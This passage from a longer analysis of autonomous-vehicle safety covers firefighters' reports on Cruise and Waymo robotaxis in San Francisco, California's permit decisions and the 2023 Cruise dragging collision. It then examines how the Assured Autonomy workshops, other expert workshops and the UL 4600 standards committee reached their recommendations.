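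Their safety ranking, which puts B last because buses do badly in crash tests, is open to challenge. Crash tests measure what happens in a collision, not how often collisions occur. They estimate that a bus carries 20 people on average, a four-seat car two and a two-seat car 1.5. If passengers split evenly between the two sizes of car, fleet A drives about 146,000 kilometres a day and B drives 92,500, or 37% less. This weakens the claim that A is safer than B, but does not prove that B is safer. The objection would be valid even if it came from a bus driver with a selfish reason to raise it.

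### What San Francisco's crews reported

By the summer of 2023, Waymo and the General Motors subsidiary Cruise were running driverless cars in San Francisco. Fire crews described their encounters with the cars on a form for unusual events, and the San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* (2023) reports go back to the spring of 2022.

On 5 April 2022, a fire engine heading to an active fire found a rubbish truck blocking its lane. An autonomous Cruise car coming the other way stopped beside the truck, and the engine could not move until the truck's driver ran back. In June, a driverless car stopped in front of charged fire hoses, then accelerated over them. A senior officer wrote "These things are going to hurt someone" on the report.

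In January 2023 a Cruise car stopped on a hose while a crew was putting out a fire, and took another five minutes to move after a firefighter reached its operator. In June a Waymo car blocked a fire station for the second time in three days. The engine inside could not answer a medical call, and it took more than eight minutes to get the car moving. In August a Cruise car tried to drive through a crash scene that police officers were shielding while one of their colleagues received treatment. An officer had to switch off the warning lights on a patrol car and move it so that the Cruise car could turn.

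It is hard to say how common such events were. In slides presented to a state regulator, the city's fire, police and transport officials counted almost 600 incidents of all kinds since driverless service began (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023, *CPUC Status Conference*). About 50 were documented in written fire department reports from 2023. The officials thought the true total was much higher, and the companies did not disclose it.

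Some of the rise in reports during 2023 must come from better reporting, so the rise is weaker evidence than it looks. Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site, found that crews had written most of their roughly 55 reports since May, as the companies expanded. But in late April a senior officer had complained that many incidents were going unreported and had told battalion chiefs to make sure crews wrote them up.

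Both the companies and the regulator stressed that none of the incidents had hurt anyone. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the outcome often depended on luck. In April 2023, a Cruise car blocked a fire engine bringing water to a reported fire, which turned out to be a false alarm. If the delay caused a death in one blocked call out of 50, the chance of getting through 55 such incidents without a death would still be 0.98⁵⁵, or about one in three.

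### What the state regulators decided

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether robotaxis are safe enough for public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses companies to carry passengers. In December 2022 Cruise asked the CPUC for permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city protested, citing 92 unplanned stops that people had reported through emergency calls in seven months, as well as cars that had blocked fire engines and run over hoses. It asked for the service to expand in smaller steps and for public data.

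Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission decided that a safety challenge to an autonomous passenger service was not a proper protest, because it tried to reopen earlier decisions and rested on policy objections. In *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), the commission called the incidents involving the cars concerning and accepted that near misses might be "important leading indicators" of serious accidents, but wrote that "these anecdotes do not represent a sufficiently robust set of facts" to change its conclusions. Its rules required a DMV permit and a complete, reasonable plan for passenger safety, but set no threshold for how well the cars had to perform.

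The commission was right to question the city's argument that Cruise's cars had far more injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The city had based this calculation on only about 790,000 miles. At the national rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about 0.6 injuries over that distance, so a single crash could reverse the comparison. But the five injury-free collisions that the commission counted in Cruise's favour were also a small sample.

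The city's other evidence did not depend on an injury rate, because a driverless car on a fire hose is a problem whether or not driverless cars crash less than human drivers do. The commission could have treated each report as a defeater and asked Cruise to answer it. Instead, it left the matter to a separate process for updating the data it collects on driverless cars, and encouraged the city to take part.

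On 7 August 2023 the commission heard from both sides. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said she was not trying to stop the technology. The city asked for cars that obey a firefighter's directions at once, recognise caution tape and stay out of marked areas around emergencies. It also wanted crews to help design and test the changes, at the companies' expense. In the *Deputy Sheriffs Letter* (2023), law-enforcement officers had already asked the commission to postpone its decision.

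Other stakeholders wanted the service. Cruise had 39 letters of support, including letters from two national organisations of blind people, who cannot drive. The commission therefore had to weigh a large benefit for some members of the public against a risk to others. The fourth step of the ethics argument is meant for this, but the commission's procedure had no equivalent step.

Three days later, after six and a half hours of public comment, the commissioners voted three to one to approve both companies' expansion (Ionescu, 2023, *California Approves Autonomous Cars Over Local Concerns*). John Reynolds, who had been Cruise's managing counsel until 2021, voted in favor. Mission Local reported that he did not intend to recuse himself. In the California Public Utilities Commission press release, he acknowledged that "we do not yet have the data" to compare the cars with human drivers.

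### The collision and the suspension

On 14 August an ambulance crew treated a pedestrian whom a human driver had critically injured. Crew members reported that two stationary Cruise cars delayed their departure and contributed to the patient's death. Cruise denied that its cars had delayed the ambulance, and nobody could show that the patient would otherwise have lived. Three days later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, seriously injuring the car's passenger. The DMV then asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

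The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) describes a collision on the evening of 2 October. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk and threw them into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles an hour before it stopped again.

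Cruise met officials the next day and showed them video that, according to the DMV, ended at the first stop. The DMV heard about the second movement from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations in every city.

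### Whether the warnings concerned the same hazard

The official documents put the warnings well before the collision, but most of them were about something else.

| Date | Source of the warning | Hazard | Compared with the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Fire crew | A stopped car blocks an engine | Different |
| June 2022 | Fire crew | A car drives over hoses | Different |
| Early 2023 | City's protest | Cars stop in traffic lanes | Different |
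| March 2023 | Fire crew | Two cars drag a fallen wire | Similar failure, different victim |
| August 2023 | Cruise's crash report | A car hits a pedestrian at 1.4 mph | Pedestrian hit, but not dragged |

The fourth warning followed a storm on 21 March 2023, when two Cruise cars drove through caution tape and caught an overhead tram or trolleybus wire on their roofs. The power was already off. The officer who reported it wrote that the car did not recognise that it had hit the wire or was dragging it for half a block. In October a Cruise car again moved off without correctly identifying what it had hit.

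By August the city had turned this report into a request for "better perception of caution tape, cones & wires". That would help a car see the next wire, but not notice something already caught on its roof or trapped beneath it. An engineer using STPA might have stated the hazard more generally, as "the car moves while attached to an object or person". The crew had supplied the necessary observation more than six months before the injury, although it is easier to pick out the one relevant report in hindsight, and we cannot know whether a better summary would have prevented the injury.

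The complaints about blocked roads might even have favoured the dangerous manoeuvre, since pulling over clears the road. Cruise said the car had moved "to avoid causing further road safety issues". There is no evidence that the complaints influenced the car's design, but they show why a team needs to consider together the hazards of blocking the road and of pulling over.

The firefighters' evidence therefore did not predict the collision, and the DMV did not cite that evidence when it suspended the permits. The department changed its decision because of a severe injury and a video that it had not seen in full.

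### What changed from 2024 to 2026

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, reported in January 2024 that Cruise staff had tried to show officials the full video but had connection problems. It also reported that the staff had not told the officials about the dragging. The engineering firm Exponent found that the car had misread the impact as a side collision and so pulled over. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report with federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service the next month.

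California also passed Assembly Bill 1777, which addresses several of the requests from August 2023. Its requirements were set to apply from July 2026. Companies must staff an emergency telephone line, fit cars with a two-way voice link, and direct their fleets away from an area within two minutes of a message from emergency officials. Police can issue a notice to the company when an empty car breaks a traffic law. The law is the clearest sign that first responders' evidence changed the rules, although the collision probably made it easier to pass.

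Waymo already had a programme for first responders. In August 2023 it said it had trained 2,500 of them, including more than 900 in San Francisco, and had changed some features after their feedback. The city replied that the training did not address the current problems and that the cars, not the responders, needed to learn. The four members of Waymo's outreach team had a combined 125 years of experience, all in law enforcement, while most of the written complaints came from firefighters.

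The city had also warned about signal failures in its slides, listing them among the situations in which cars must respond promptly to people directing traffic. Twenty-eight months later, on 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company paused its service. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation, and that these requests had piled up.

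A remote team that copes on a normal day can be far too small for an event such as a power cut. Suppose 800 cars each need two minutes of help every ten hours, which keeps fewer than three people busy. If a power cut means each car needs two minutes of help six times an hour, the company needs 160 people.

In Austin, Texas, the school district recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. The district reported more cases after a software update, and Waymo then recalled its software in December 2025. The district's complaints were hard to dismiss because its buses carry cameras, so it did not depend on Waymo for footage.

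### How knowledge gets back to the company and the regulator

| Channel | What it picks up | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fire and police reports | Interference that causes no crash | Busy crews leave things out |
| Complaints and emergency calls | Blocked streets, frightened passengers | Many people never report |
| Remote-operator logs and car video | Nearly every stop and request for help | The company holds them |
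| Mandatory crash reports | Collisions | Near misses do not count |
| Independent investigation | Causes, including management failures | It usually starts after an injury |

San Francisco's fire crews had trouble reporting incidents involving autonomous vehicles. In June 2023 a Waymo car held up a fire engine on an emergency call for over two minutes. The officer had no time to take photographs, and headquarters sent the report back because it was on the wrong form. Crews also often failed to get the car's number plate, and a company may be unable to find the event in its logs without it.

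Remote operators did not always resolve problems and sometimes caused them. In one report, a Waymo operator told firefighters that he understood their instructions, but the car did not move. In another, nobody answered a battalion chief who knocked repeatedly on the window. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reporters' Transcript* (2023), Cruise had to retrieve 177 stuck cars in the first six and a half months of 2023. It attributed about 17% of these events to remote staff ordering a stop too early, a cause that would not appear in a log of only the car's actions.

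In Safe Autonomy's *A Snapshot of Cruise Crash Reporting Transparency* (2023), Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, compared federal and California crash databases for July and August 2023. Of the 39 Cruise crashes in the federal database, 31 were missing from California's. Seven of the missing crashes involved actual or possible injuries, including the one with the fire engine. Cruise may not have broken any rule, because California required these reports only for cars that were "testing", not for those in commercial "deployment".

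Regulators can use one channel to check another, as the DMV did by accident when a different agency mentioned the second movement. They could also estimate how many events every channel misses. Suppose the company logs 40 blocked emergency calls in a month, fire crews report 20, and eight appear on both lists. The crews have reported a fifth of the company's events. If the two lists are independent, the crews' 20 reports are also about a fifth of all events, so the total is around 100. If dramatic events are more likely to reach both lists, the true number is higher.

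Independent investigators can find causes that no database contains, but they tend to arrive late. On 19 September 2023, 13 days before the collision, two members of Congress asked the federal road-safety regulator for more detailed robotaxi data (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, *Bay Area Lawmakers Want Cruise and Waymo To Turn Over Safety Data*, 2023).

### How the companies reply

Companies say some of this information is confidential, reasonably so for passengers' journeys, which could reveal where somebody lives, and for software that competitors could copy. But Cruise also withheld street names that California had already published from its federal reports. Koopman thinks it also claimed confidentiality to withhold the dragging from the federal report of the October collision. A company could publish the number of stops, their length and their general causes without exposing passengers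 or trade secrets, and show the full records to the regulator and an independent reviewer.

Companies also say that many alarming stops are only caution. Cruise told the commission that its cars stop when that is the safest thing to do, and that retrievals had fallen from an average of one per 11,500 miles to one per 30,000 miles in June. That is a real improvement if the figures are right, and a car that never stopped when it could not handle a situation would be worse. However, stopping is safe only if nobody needs the space. A company that calls a report a false alarm should have to say what it checked, and the crew that made the report should be able to see the answer.

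After the October collision, a Cruise spokesperson told the broadcaster KQED that the company was studying the car's response to an "extremely rare event". Such a collision is rare, since one car has to throw a pedestrian under another, but it could still recur in a large enough fleet, like the rare swerving fault in the discussion of the British rules. To prepare for it, the designers needed only to ask what their own car should do after hitting someone, without foreseeing the first car's part. A car that cannot tell whether a person is underneath it should stay where it is.

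## How expert workshops arrive at recommendations

Much of the published advice on assuring autonomous systems comes from workshops, where experts meet for a day or a week and then publish a joint report. Readers tend to trust such a report more than one person's opinion because many informed people seem to endorse it. How much trust it deserves depends on whom the organisers invited, what they asked and who wrote up the answers.

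The 2020 American report *Assured Autonomy* is a useful case to study because its sponsor put the agendas of all three workshops online, along with staff notes from the first. Readers can compare what people said in October 2019 with what the organisers published a year later.

### Who asked for the Assured Autonomy workshops

The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program (NITRD) coordinates US federal research on computing. Two of its working groups, one on robotics and one on networked physical systems, requested the workshops, according to slides Ufuk Topcu later presented on *Assured Autonomy*. The Computing Community Consortium (CCC), part of the Computing Research Association (CRA), sponsored them, and the National Science Foundation supported the work with a grant. Topcu, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the seven organisers, all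 from universities or university laboratories.

Research agencies wanted advice about research, and researchers supplied it. The organisers hoped agencies would use the findings to plan their programmes and policymakers would use them to set priorities. Nobody had asked them whether a particular car or robot was safe enough to use. It was therefore reasonable for the report to recommend research, though it offers little help to a fire chief dealing with driverless taxis.

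### What the first two workshops discussed

The first workshop met in Arlington, Virginia, for two days in October 2019 to look for problems. The second met in Phoenix, Arizona, in February 2020 to look for research that might solve those problems. Both alternated panels with breakout groups and ended with time for writing.

The choice of panels affected which topics reached the recommendations. CRA's *Assured Autonomy Workshop #1* (2019) was meant to cover five areas of application: mobility, defence, health and medicine, civilian infrastructure, and space. But only mobility, defence and space got their own panels. Julian Goldman, a doctor at Massachusetts General Hospital, had to make the case for medicine on a general panel about safety.

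One example was a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers. A relative presses the button while the patient is asleep, an alarm sounds, and the nurse is slow to respond because earlier alarms were false. By the time she arrives, the patient has died of an overdose. A system that monitored two signals at once could have stopped the drug automatically. One breakout group considered using anaesthesia as its main example.

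Goldman is not on the list for either of the later workshops, and none of the final report's use cases is about treating patients. They cover air taxis, space, smart cities, road vehicles and robots for environmental work such as sorting waste. By contrast, Hiro Ono of NASA, who described a possible lander for Jupiter's moon Europa on the first day, also attended the last workshop, and the final report includes the lander and its 20-day lifespan. The organisers acknowledge that the use cases are "highly biased toward the interests of a subset of the workshop participants".

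The wording of the questions mattered too. *Panel Summaries and Notes* (Humphrey, Shrobe and colleagues, 2020) records that one breakout group had to discuss why assured autonomy was becoming critical, and what would happen "if we don't care about assured autonomy now". The group answered that companies could lose their business case, investment could dry up, or a catastrophic accident could happen. The first of the final report's 13 findings is that "no good can come from autonomy without proper assurance". That may be true, but people asked only what could go wrong without assurance are unlikely to mention the drawbacks of demanding too much of it.

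Members of Goldman's panel cited an estimate that preventable medical errors kill between 210,000 and 440,000 Americans a year, and pointed out that keeping useful machines out of hospitals could therefore also lead to deaths. Goldman called the data very soft. The final report's introduction warns that overly strict requirements may stifle innovation, but the findings do not include this warning.

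### How the participants discussed the draft

The organisers presented their draft at the third workshop, held online on 29 July 2020. According to the agenda in CRA's *Assured Autonomy #3* (2020), the breakout groups had 30 minutes for the 13 findings, or about two minutes and 20 seconds per finding. In a group of six, each person would have had less than 25 seconds per finding. The groups had another 30 minutes for the recommendations, followed by half an hour of reporting back and general discussion. The longest breakout session, at 45 minutes, was about autonomy after COVID-19, which may explain why the smart-cities use case is mostly about managing a pandemic.

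Participants could influence the text in other ways. The organisers held separate online panels, and CCC's *Assured Autonomy Workshop Report Released* (2020) thanks people for contributing to drafts. But there is no published record of a vote or of the changes anyone requested, so it is unclear whether everyone enthusiastically supported the findings or just had no serious objection they could raise in the time.

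Comparing the notes with the final text gives some idea of what drafting does:

| In the notes from October 2019 | In the final report |
|---|---|
| Opinions on how much more reliable than humans self-driving cars must be range from 2 times to 1,000 times | "How safe is safe enough" is an open question, with no figures |
| Funding agencies should insist that every team includes an expert on how people and machines work together | Research should be interdisciplinary |
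| There are some systems that nobody can assure | No finding or recommendation on this |
| Cars sometimes need to cross a solid line, so their rules need an order of priority | Kept, in the discussion of road vehicles, without the example |

The biggest loss is in the first row. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at Topcu's university, attributed the figure of 2 to Elon Musk, 100 to Ford and 1,000 to Intel's subsidiary Mobileye. A regulator would want to know that people in the industry disagree by a factor of 500. Only the question was kept, because a large group can agree on a question more easily than on a number.

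The recommendation in the second row became less useful in practice. A funding agency could easily have added the original condition to its next call for proposals. It is much harder to tell whether an agency has followed advice to be interdisciplinary.

### From 13 findings to a network of institutes

The findings range from technical points, such as the many ways to attack an autonomous system, to the need for better education and a national research strategy. The recommendations are more concentrated. There are 11 of them, addressed to different groups, and six concern a proposed "network of institutes on autonomy":

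- Research funders should coordinate its creation.
- The network should make possible wider collaboration than today's, including with disciplines now considered peripheral.
- It should bring universities, industry and government closer together.
- It should give the public and policymakers objective information.
- NITRD and the CRA should set up a working group, with all stakeholders represented, to design it.
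- They should also support that group in advocating for it.

The other five recommendations are for researchers to take a broad view of interdependent problems, and for educators to match their teaching to what employers need, give students skills from several disciplines and widen the workforce.

The argument for the network is that safety, security, privacy, law and ethics affect each other, that no single discipline can handle them all, and that nobody is coordinating the work. This supports some kind of coordination but does not show that new institutes are the best kind, because the organisers do not compare them with cheaper options such as joint grants or a shared incident database. They also give no budget, timetable or number of institutes.

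The organisers also overstate the gap, writing that there was "no national research program searching for answers". The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, already had a programme also called *Assured Autonomy*, which a panel had mentioned at the first workshop. The organisers may have meant that no programme covered civilian as well as military uses, which would be a more reasonable complaint.

The advice to educators is better supported, by a survey on aerospace autonomy of 132 people in universities, industry and government. Between 80% and 90% of those in industry and government saw an urgent need for graduates with a background in autonomy, but only 30% were confident that new recruits were ready for the work. Academics rated machine learning as the most important topic, while employers were more concerned about safety, cybersecurity, system integration and certification. Missy Cummings,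 one of the organisers, also co-wrote the survey, but its results are not flattering to universities.

### What happened to the finding about unequal effects

One of the 13 findings is that "the public will perceive and be affected by autonomy unevenly". The organisers add that differences between demographic groups matter even more than those between other stakeholders.

The later chapters of the report give examples of this. Driverless lorries could benefit shareholders and harm truck drivers without violating anyone's legal rights. Rebuilding streets around driverless cars could change how residents get around. In recycling, waste-sorters are injured twice as often as the industry average, but today's robots can do only the tasks that are already easiest and safest for people. A company that wanted quick savings would automate those tasks and leave the dangerous work to its staff.

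The same chapters also propose that governments stop companies from shifting risk onto the public without justification and make sure that the benefits are shared. However, none of the 11 recommendations is addressed to a regulator or legislature, and none mentions unequal effects. The closest are the calls for a more diverse workforce and for a working group that represents all stakeholders. Diverse engineers may notice sooner that a system works badly for wheelchair users, but checks for such problems are still needed.

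A recommendation that followed from the finding would have been easy to write. For instance, funders could require every project to report expected benefits and injuries separately for each group, which would reveal a transfer of risk between groups like the one under the hypothetical System A.

After publication, Topcu repeated the finding in the Oden Institute's *More Voices Needed to Design Autonomous Systems ‘We Can Trust’* (2020), a university news story. In his slides the following year, he wrote that the public would be affected "differently" rather than "unevenly". "Differently" is milder because it does not suggest that anyone fares worse. There is no public evidence that an agency acted on the finding.

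### Who took part

The organisers wanted stronger connections between academia, industry, regulators, policymakers and the public. The 75 names on the published list are divided very unequally among these five groups.

| Stakeholder | People on the list |
|---|---|
| Academia | 39 |
| Industry | 4 (three from companies, one from a trade association) |
| Regulators | At most 4 (three from the Department of Transportation, one from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission) |
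| Policymakers | 23 other federal employees, 13 of them in defence or the National Security Agency, and no legislators |
| The public | None |
| Others | 4 CRA and CCC staff, 1 doctor |

The list includes no union, insurer, fire service, disability group or consumer organisation, partly because the workshops began with a narrower set of stakeholders in mind. CRA's *Assured Autonomy Workshop Series* describes the aim as a dialogue among stakeholders in "industry, government and academia". The findings later included the public as a stakeholder too.

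The list gives each person's employer but not their discipline, so any count by discipline is rough. About ten of the 75 are known mainly for studying or treating people, including the psychologist Nancy Cooke, the philosopher David Danks and Goldman. Most of the rest are engineers or computer scientists.

The group that discussed the draft at the third workshop was even narrower. The list marks 29 people as present: 16 from universities, ten from federal agencies, two from the staff of CRA and CCC, and one from a company. Six of them were organisers, who were discussing their own text.

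The publicity gives a larger total. CCC credits "over 100 members of the research community", and Topcu's slides mention more than 100 participants. The report names 80 people, including five who are not on the list but are thanked for help with writing. The others may have been on the separate online panels or in the NITRD working groups, whose members the report thanks without naming. The figure could well be right, but readers cannot check who the unnamed people were or whether they saw the recommendations.

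CCC offered to pay for everyone's travel to Phoenix, according to CRA's *Assured Autonomy Workshop #2* (2020). That helps academics with small budgets, but a bus driver could use the offer only after hearing about the workshop.

The organisers called the report "an invitation - not a final statement" for an effort more interdisciplinary than any before it. So it is fair to read the 13 findings as what a group of mostly technical researchers and officials thought in 2020, but it would be wrong to cite them as the agreed position of everyone with a stake in autonomous systems.

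### Whether the institutes followed

The network does not appear to exist. No body with that name or purpose is easy to find, and neither is a national research strategy specifically for assurance. It is still hard to prove that nothing came of a proposal, since agencies do not always say where their ideas come from.

Topcu was still looking for support in 2021, when he presented *Assured Autonomy* at a meeting of the National Robotics Initiative, a federal research programme. His next steps were to "nurture grassroots advocacy" and to get assured autonomy into the programme's next round, which he marked with a question mark.

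*The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy* (LaPointe, Dahbura and colleagues, 2021) describes an institute that sounds like a member of such a network, but the institute belongs to one university. The participant list includes LaPointe and Dahbura as employees of the institute, so it already existed when the report came out.

The report has had at least one modest effect on later work. Abeywickrama and colleagues used its definition of assured autonomy, "understanding and mitigating risks of operating autonomous systems in our society", as background for the workshop they held in Manchester in 2024. A shared definition is useful, but the organisers had hoped for much more.

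### How other workshops were set up

Four later workshops on similar subjects used quite different methods.

| Workshop | Who came | What they worked from | How their views became a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin, August 2022 | 30 invited people from universities, regulators and industry | The same prepared questions for three groups | The editors merged the groups' answers |
| Dagstuhl, Germany, April 2024 | Researchers and many industrial engineers | Five themes chosen in advance | Session summaries, with no names attached |
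| Lorentz Center, Netherlands, June 2024 | 31 named people, all but one from universities or research institutes | Three topics, 11 case studies and a blank roadmap | The organisers combined three groups' roadmaps |
| Manchester, September 2024 | Six regulatory and assurance bodies, the hosts and industry | Three questions and the hosts' case studies | The hosts sorted anonymous answers under their own headings |

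The Lorentz Center workshop shows most clearly how the choice of participants affects the results. Farrell and colleagues wanted to unite two research communities, one that uses mathematics to verify systems and one that builds software agents. Three groups filled in a blank roadmap by saying what the future should look like, how to get there and what the milestones were. One near-term milestone is to combine two ways of organising an autonomous system's software, a control loop that adapts to change and an agent that reasons about its goals. The idea may be excellent, but a group with fewer agent researchers would probably not have made it a milestone for the whole field.

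The choice of participants also affected how they saw the public. Farrell and colleagues call the public "a very important stakeholder", but expect to win its acceptance through education, science communication, successful pilots and ethical arguments, which are all ways to change the public's mind. The roadmap has no step for revising the research plans in response to public objections, and nobody from a patients' group or a residents' association attended who could have suggested one.

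Inviting regulators suited the purpose of the Manchester workshop, which was to learn what evidence they expect. The host was CRADLE, a research partnership between the University of Manchester and the engineering company Amentum, and the guests included regulators for nuclear power, aviation and shipping. To protect the regulators' anonymity, Abeywickrama and colleagues organised the answers under CRADLE's five work packages, such as "Components" and "Interactions".

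Anonymity lets officials speak without committing their agencies, but here it also removed information that a developer needs. The report does not show whether the demands for human intervention and for robots that handle failures alone came from different regulators or the same one. A company may have to satisfy only one of these demands if they came from different regulators, but it has a much harder problem if a single regulator made both.

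The Dagstuhl seminar also left its text unattributed, but Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues recorded more of the disagreement in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*. For example, they report that some researchers treat a safety case as a model for a computer to evaluate, while others treat it mainly as a way for people to communicate.

The seminar also discussed how to measure the safety of machine learning in two parallel sessions and published a summary of each. Both groups started from the view that safety is a property of the whole system, not of one component. The first concluded that a systematic engineering approach could overcome the obstacles, and wanted to attach measurements to requirements. The second put more emphasis on measurements that legislators could write into law. The sessions were given different aspects of the problem,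 which may partly explain the difference, but people who read only one summary would still come away with different priorities depending on which one they read.

### What merging the groups' answers hides

At the workshop's earlier meetings, each group discussed a different topic. At the 2022 meeting in Dublin, three groups discussed the same questions, so the editors could have measured variation between the groups by counting how many raised each point. Instead, *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (Thieme, Ramos and colleagues, 2023) merged the answers into one account, as an attempt to represent the view of all the participants.

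Suppose each group has a 30% chance of raising a particular point, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the three groups raises it, so that it can appear in the merged report, is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

The chance that exactly one group raises it is 3 × 0.3 × 0.7², or about 0.44. So about two-thirds of such points in the merged report (0.44 / 0.66) would come from a single group, and about 4% (0.027 / 0.66) from all three. A reader would see all of them presented as the workshop's view.

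A merged list is fine for finding hazards, because a good idea is useful even if only one person thought of it. It is less suitable for setting priorities, because a funder would want to know which points every group raised. The editors could fix this by printing beside each point the number of groups that raised it. Farrell and colleagues partly addressed this by labelling each item on their combined roadmap with the question it answered, but they did not identify the group that proposed it.

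Agreement between workshops can mislead readers in a similar way. Michael Fisher, a computer scientist at Manchester, attended the second Assured Autonomy workshop and the Lorentz Center workshop, and helped organise the one in Manchester. Philip Koopman, who compared the databases of Cruise's crashes, took part in Assured Autonomy and helped organise the Dagstuhl seminar. They are obvious people to invite, and they help spread ideas between workshops. But if three reports all call for better assurance cases, that may be partly because some of the same people attended each workshop.

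### Whether such reports are requests for money

A sceptic could say that none of this matters, because researchers will always recommend more research. There is plenty of evidence for this. Assured Autonomy's main recommendation is a set of new institutes, and it asks the workshops' sponsors to help campaign for them. According to the notes by Humphrey and colleagues, Cummings told the first workshop that the country underfunds autonomy. Farrell and colleagues expect their workshop to lead to grants and project proposals, and Abeywickrama and colleagues end with their own partnership's research plans.

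CCC's announcement of Assured Autonomy makes the interest harder to see because it leaves out the recommendations addressed to research funders and to the CRA itself. It reproduces those for researchers, educators and the network, and links to the full report, which is publicly available.

A recommendation can be right even if the participants stand to gain from it. The people who know which tests are missing are usually the people who would be paid to develop them, and in this case government agencies had asked for their advice. Still, because the participants had an interest, a reader should look for reasons beyond their agreement, and there are few such reasons for the network.

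The same reasoning gives extra weight to what participants said against their own interests, which is more useful to a regulator than another call for collaboration. The Dagstuhl participants, who discussed formal methods at length, thought formal models of neural networks were unlikely ever to become feasible. Farrell and colleagues, whose workshop was partly for specialists in formal methods, warn against assuming that these methods are always the answer. They also suggest that AI may sometimes be best used in the parts of a system that are not critical to safety.

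Some of the proposals would also be useful no matter who received the grants. Farrell and colleagues want shared test cases and a common vocabulary within ten years, so that teams' results can be compared. The one-day Manchester workshop gave developers an early idea of what regulators will ask for. Workshops are best at setting a common agenda, which requires much less evidence than deciding how to spend a large budget or how a machine should behave.

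In June 2022, more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped in a San Francisco street and blocked it for a couple of hours. In the proceedings of the Dublin workshop, Thieme and colleagues concluded that stopping is not always the safest way to fail, and urged developers to work out what a safe failure means in each situation. That was good advice, and the city's firefighters were reporting the same problem. Thieme and colleagues also suggested that the cars might have caused less disruption if they had driven to a parking space before stopping. Seven months after the proceedings came out, a Cruise car tried to pull over with a pedestrian underneath it, which showed that moving before stopping can also be dangerous.

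## How standards committees and formal panels reach consensus, and what it changes

Unlike the workshops described so far, standards committees and formal panels have a fixed rule for deciding when their members agree. The rule may require a certain share of the votes, a text that every member will sign, or a high enough score on a questionnaire. A consensus report presents its contents as the shared view of a group of experts, so its weight depends partly on which rule the group followed.

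### How a committee votes on UL 4600

UL 4600 is an American standard for judging whether the safety case for an autonomous product is complete and believable. The non-profit Underwriters Laboratories published it on 1 April 2020. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* traces the project to a talk in April 2018, a month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Philip Koopman was the main technical contributor.

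The organisation's standards arm is now called UL Standards & Engagement, or ULSE. The first edition of UL 4600 passed under earlier rules, but the current ones, set out by ULSE (2025), work like this:

1. Anybody can propose a change online, with exact wording and a reason.
2. The committee chair, usually a member of ULSE's staff without a vote, appoints the voting members. Each belongs to one of eight interest categories, according to who employs or sponsors them. Producers, suppliers, regulators and consumers are four of these. No category may hold more than half the seats, and the target is a third at most.
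3. Members have at least 14 days to vote yes, no or abstain. A no vote needs a technical reason. Members of the public can comment but not vote.
4. The proposal has consensus if a majority of members return a ballot and at least two-thirds of the yes and no votes are yes.
5. Every relevant comment gets a written answer, with a reason if the committee rejects it. Members then read the objections and answers, and have at least two weeks to change their votes, or four if the text has changed in substance.
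6. If two-thirds still agree, the proposal passes. Objectors can appeal, but only about procedure or membership.

Step 5 is the best part of the procedure because it requires a ULSE committee to answer each relevant objection, whereas California's regulator could dismiss the San Francisco fire crews' reports as anecdotes without answering them one by one. But the committee's chair decides which objections are relevant. If the chair finds that the reasons for a no vote have nothing to do with the proposal, the vote is excluded from the two-thirds calculation.

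A proposal can also pass with yes votes from a minority of the committee. In a committee of 30, if a bare majority of 16 members return ballots, 11 yes votes are enough. That should rarely happen, because staff follow up on missing ballots and the chair can remove members who repeatedly fail to vote.

### What the UL 4600 committee agreed on

The committee had 31 experts when it approved the standard. FOURIN's *米国、世界初のレベル 4 自律走行車の安全規格* (2020), from a Japanese trade monthly, reports that by October 2020 the committee had 32 member organisations and another 190 stakeholders could comment but not vote. It lists the 22 members that had agreed to be named. Twelve are companies that make vehicles, driving systems, chips or engineering software. The others are four research organisations, three universities, two transport departments and an insurer. Mobility Engineering also lists a second insurer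 and a consumer group, the Center for Auto Safety. Nobody on either list represents pedestrians, disabled people or firefighters, though some members remain unnamed.

ULSE's limits on each category might not stop industry from outvoting everyone else, because carmakers count as producers and chipmakers as suppliers. Suppose a committee of 30 has ten producers and ten suppliers. Neither category exceeds a third, but together they hold exactly two-thirds of the votes, so they could pass a proposal that every consumer, regulator and academic opposed. Producers' and suppliers' interests sometimes differ, though, and a company that sells sensors might welcome a rule that a carmaker considers too expensive.

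The resulting 281-page document consists mostly of things to consider, from lightning striking a moving car to black tyre marks on fresh tarmac. According to Underwriters Laboratories' *Intent and key principles*, it sets no acceptable level of risk, no pass mark and no requirements for the ethics of releasing a product. This probably made agreement easier, because a carmaker and a consumer group can both accept that a safety case should deal with lightning even if they could not agree on how many deaths are tolerable.

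Agreement on UL 4600 can change only so much, because companies follow the standard voluntarily and choose their own threshold for risk. They need an independent assessor, but the assessor may be an employee, and the company can keep the result private. As Koopman told Mobility Engineering, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". If a company uses the standard well, pedestrians gain a more thorough safety case, but the standard gives them no way to check it.

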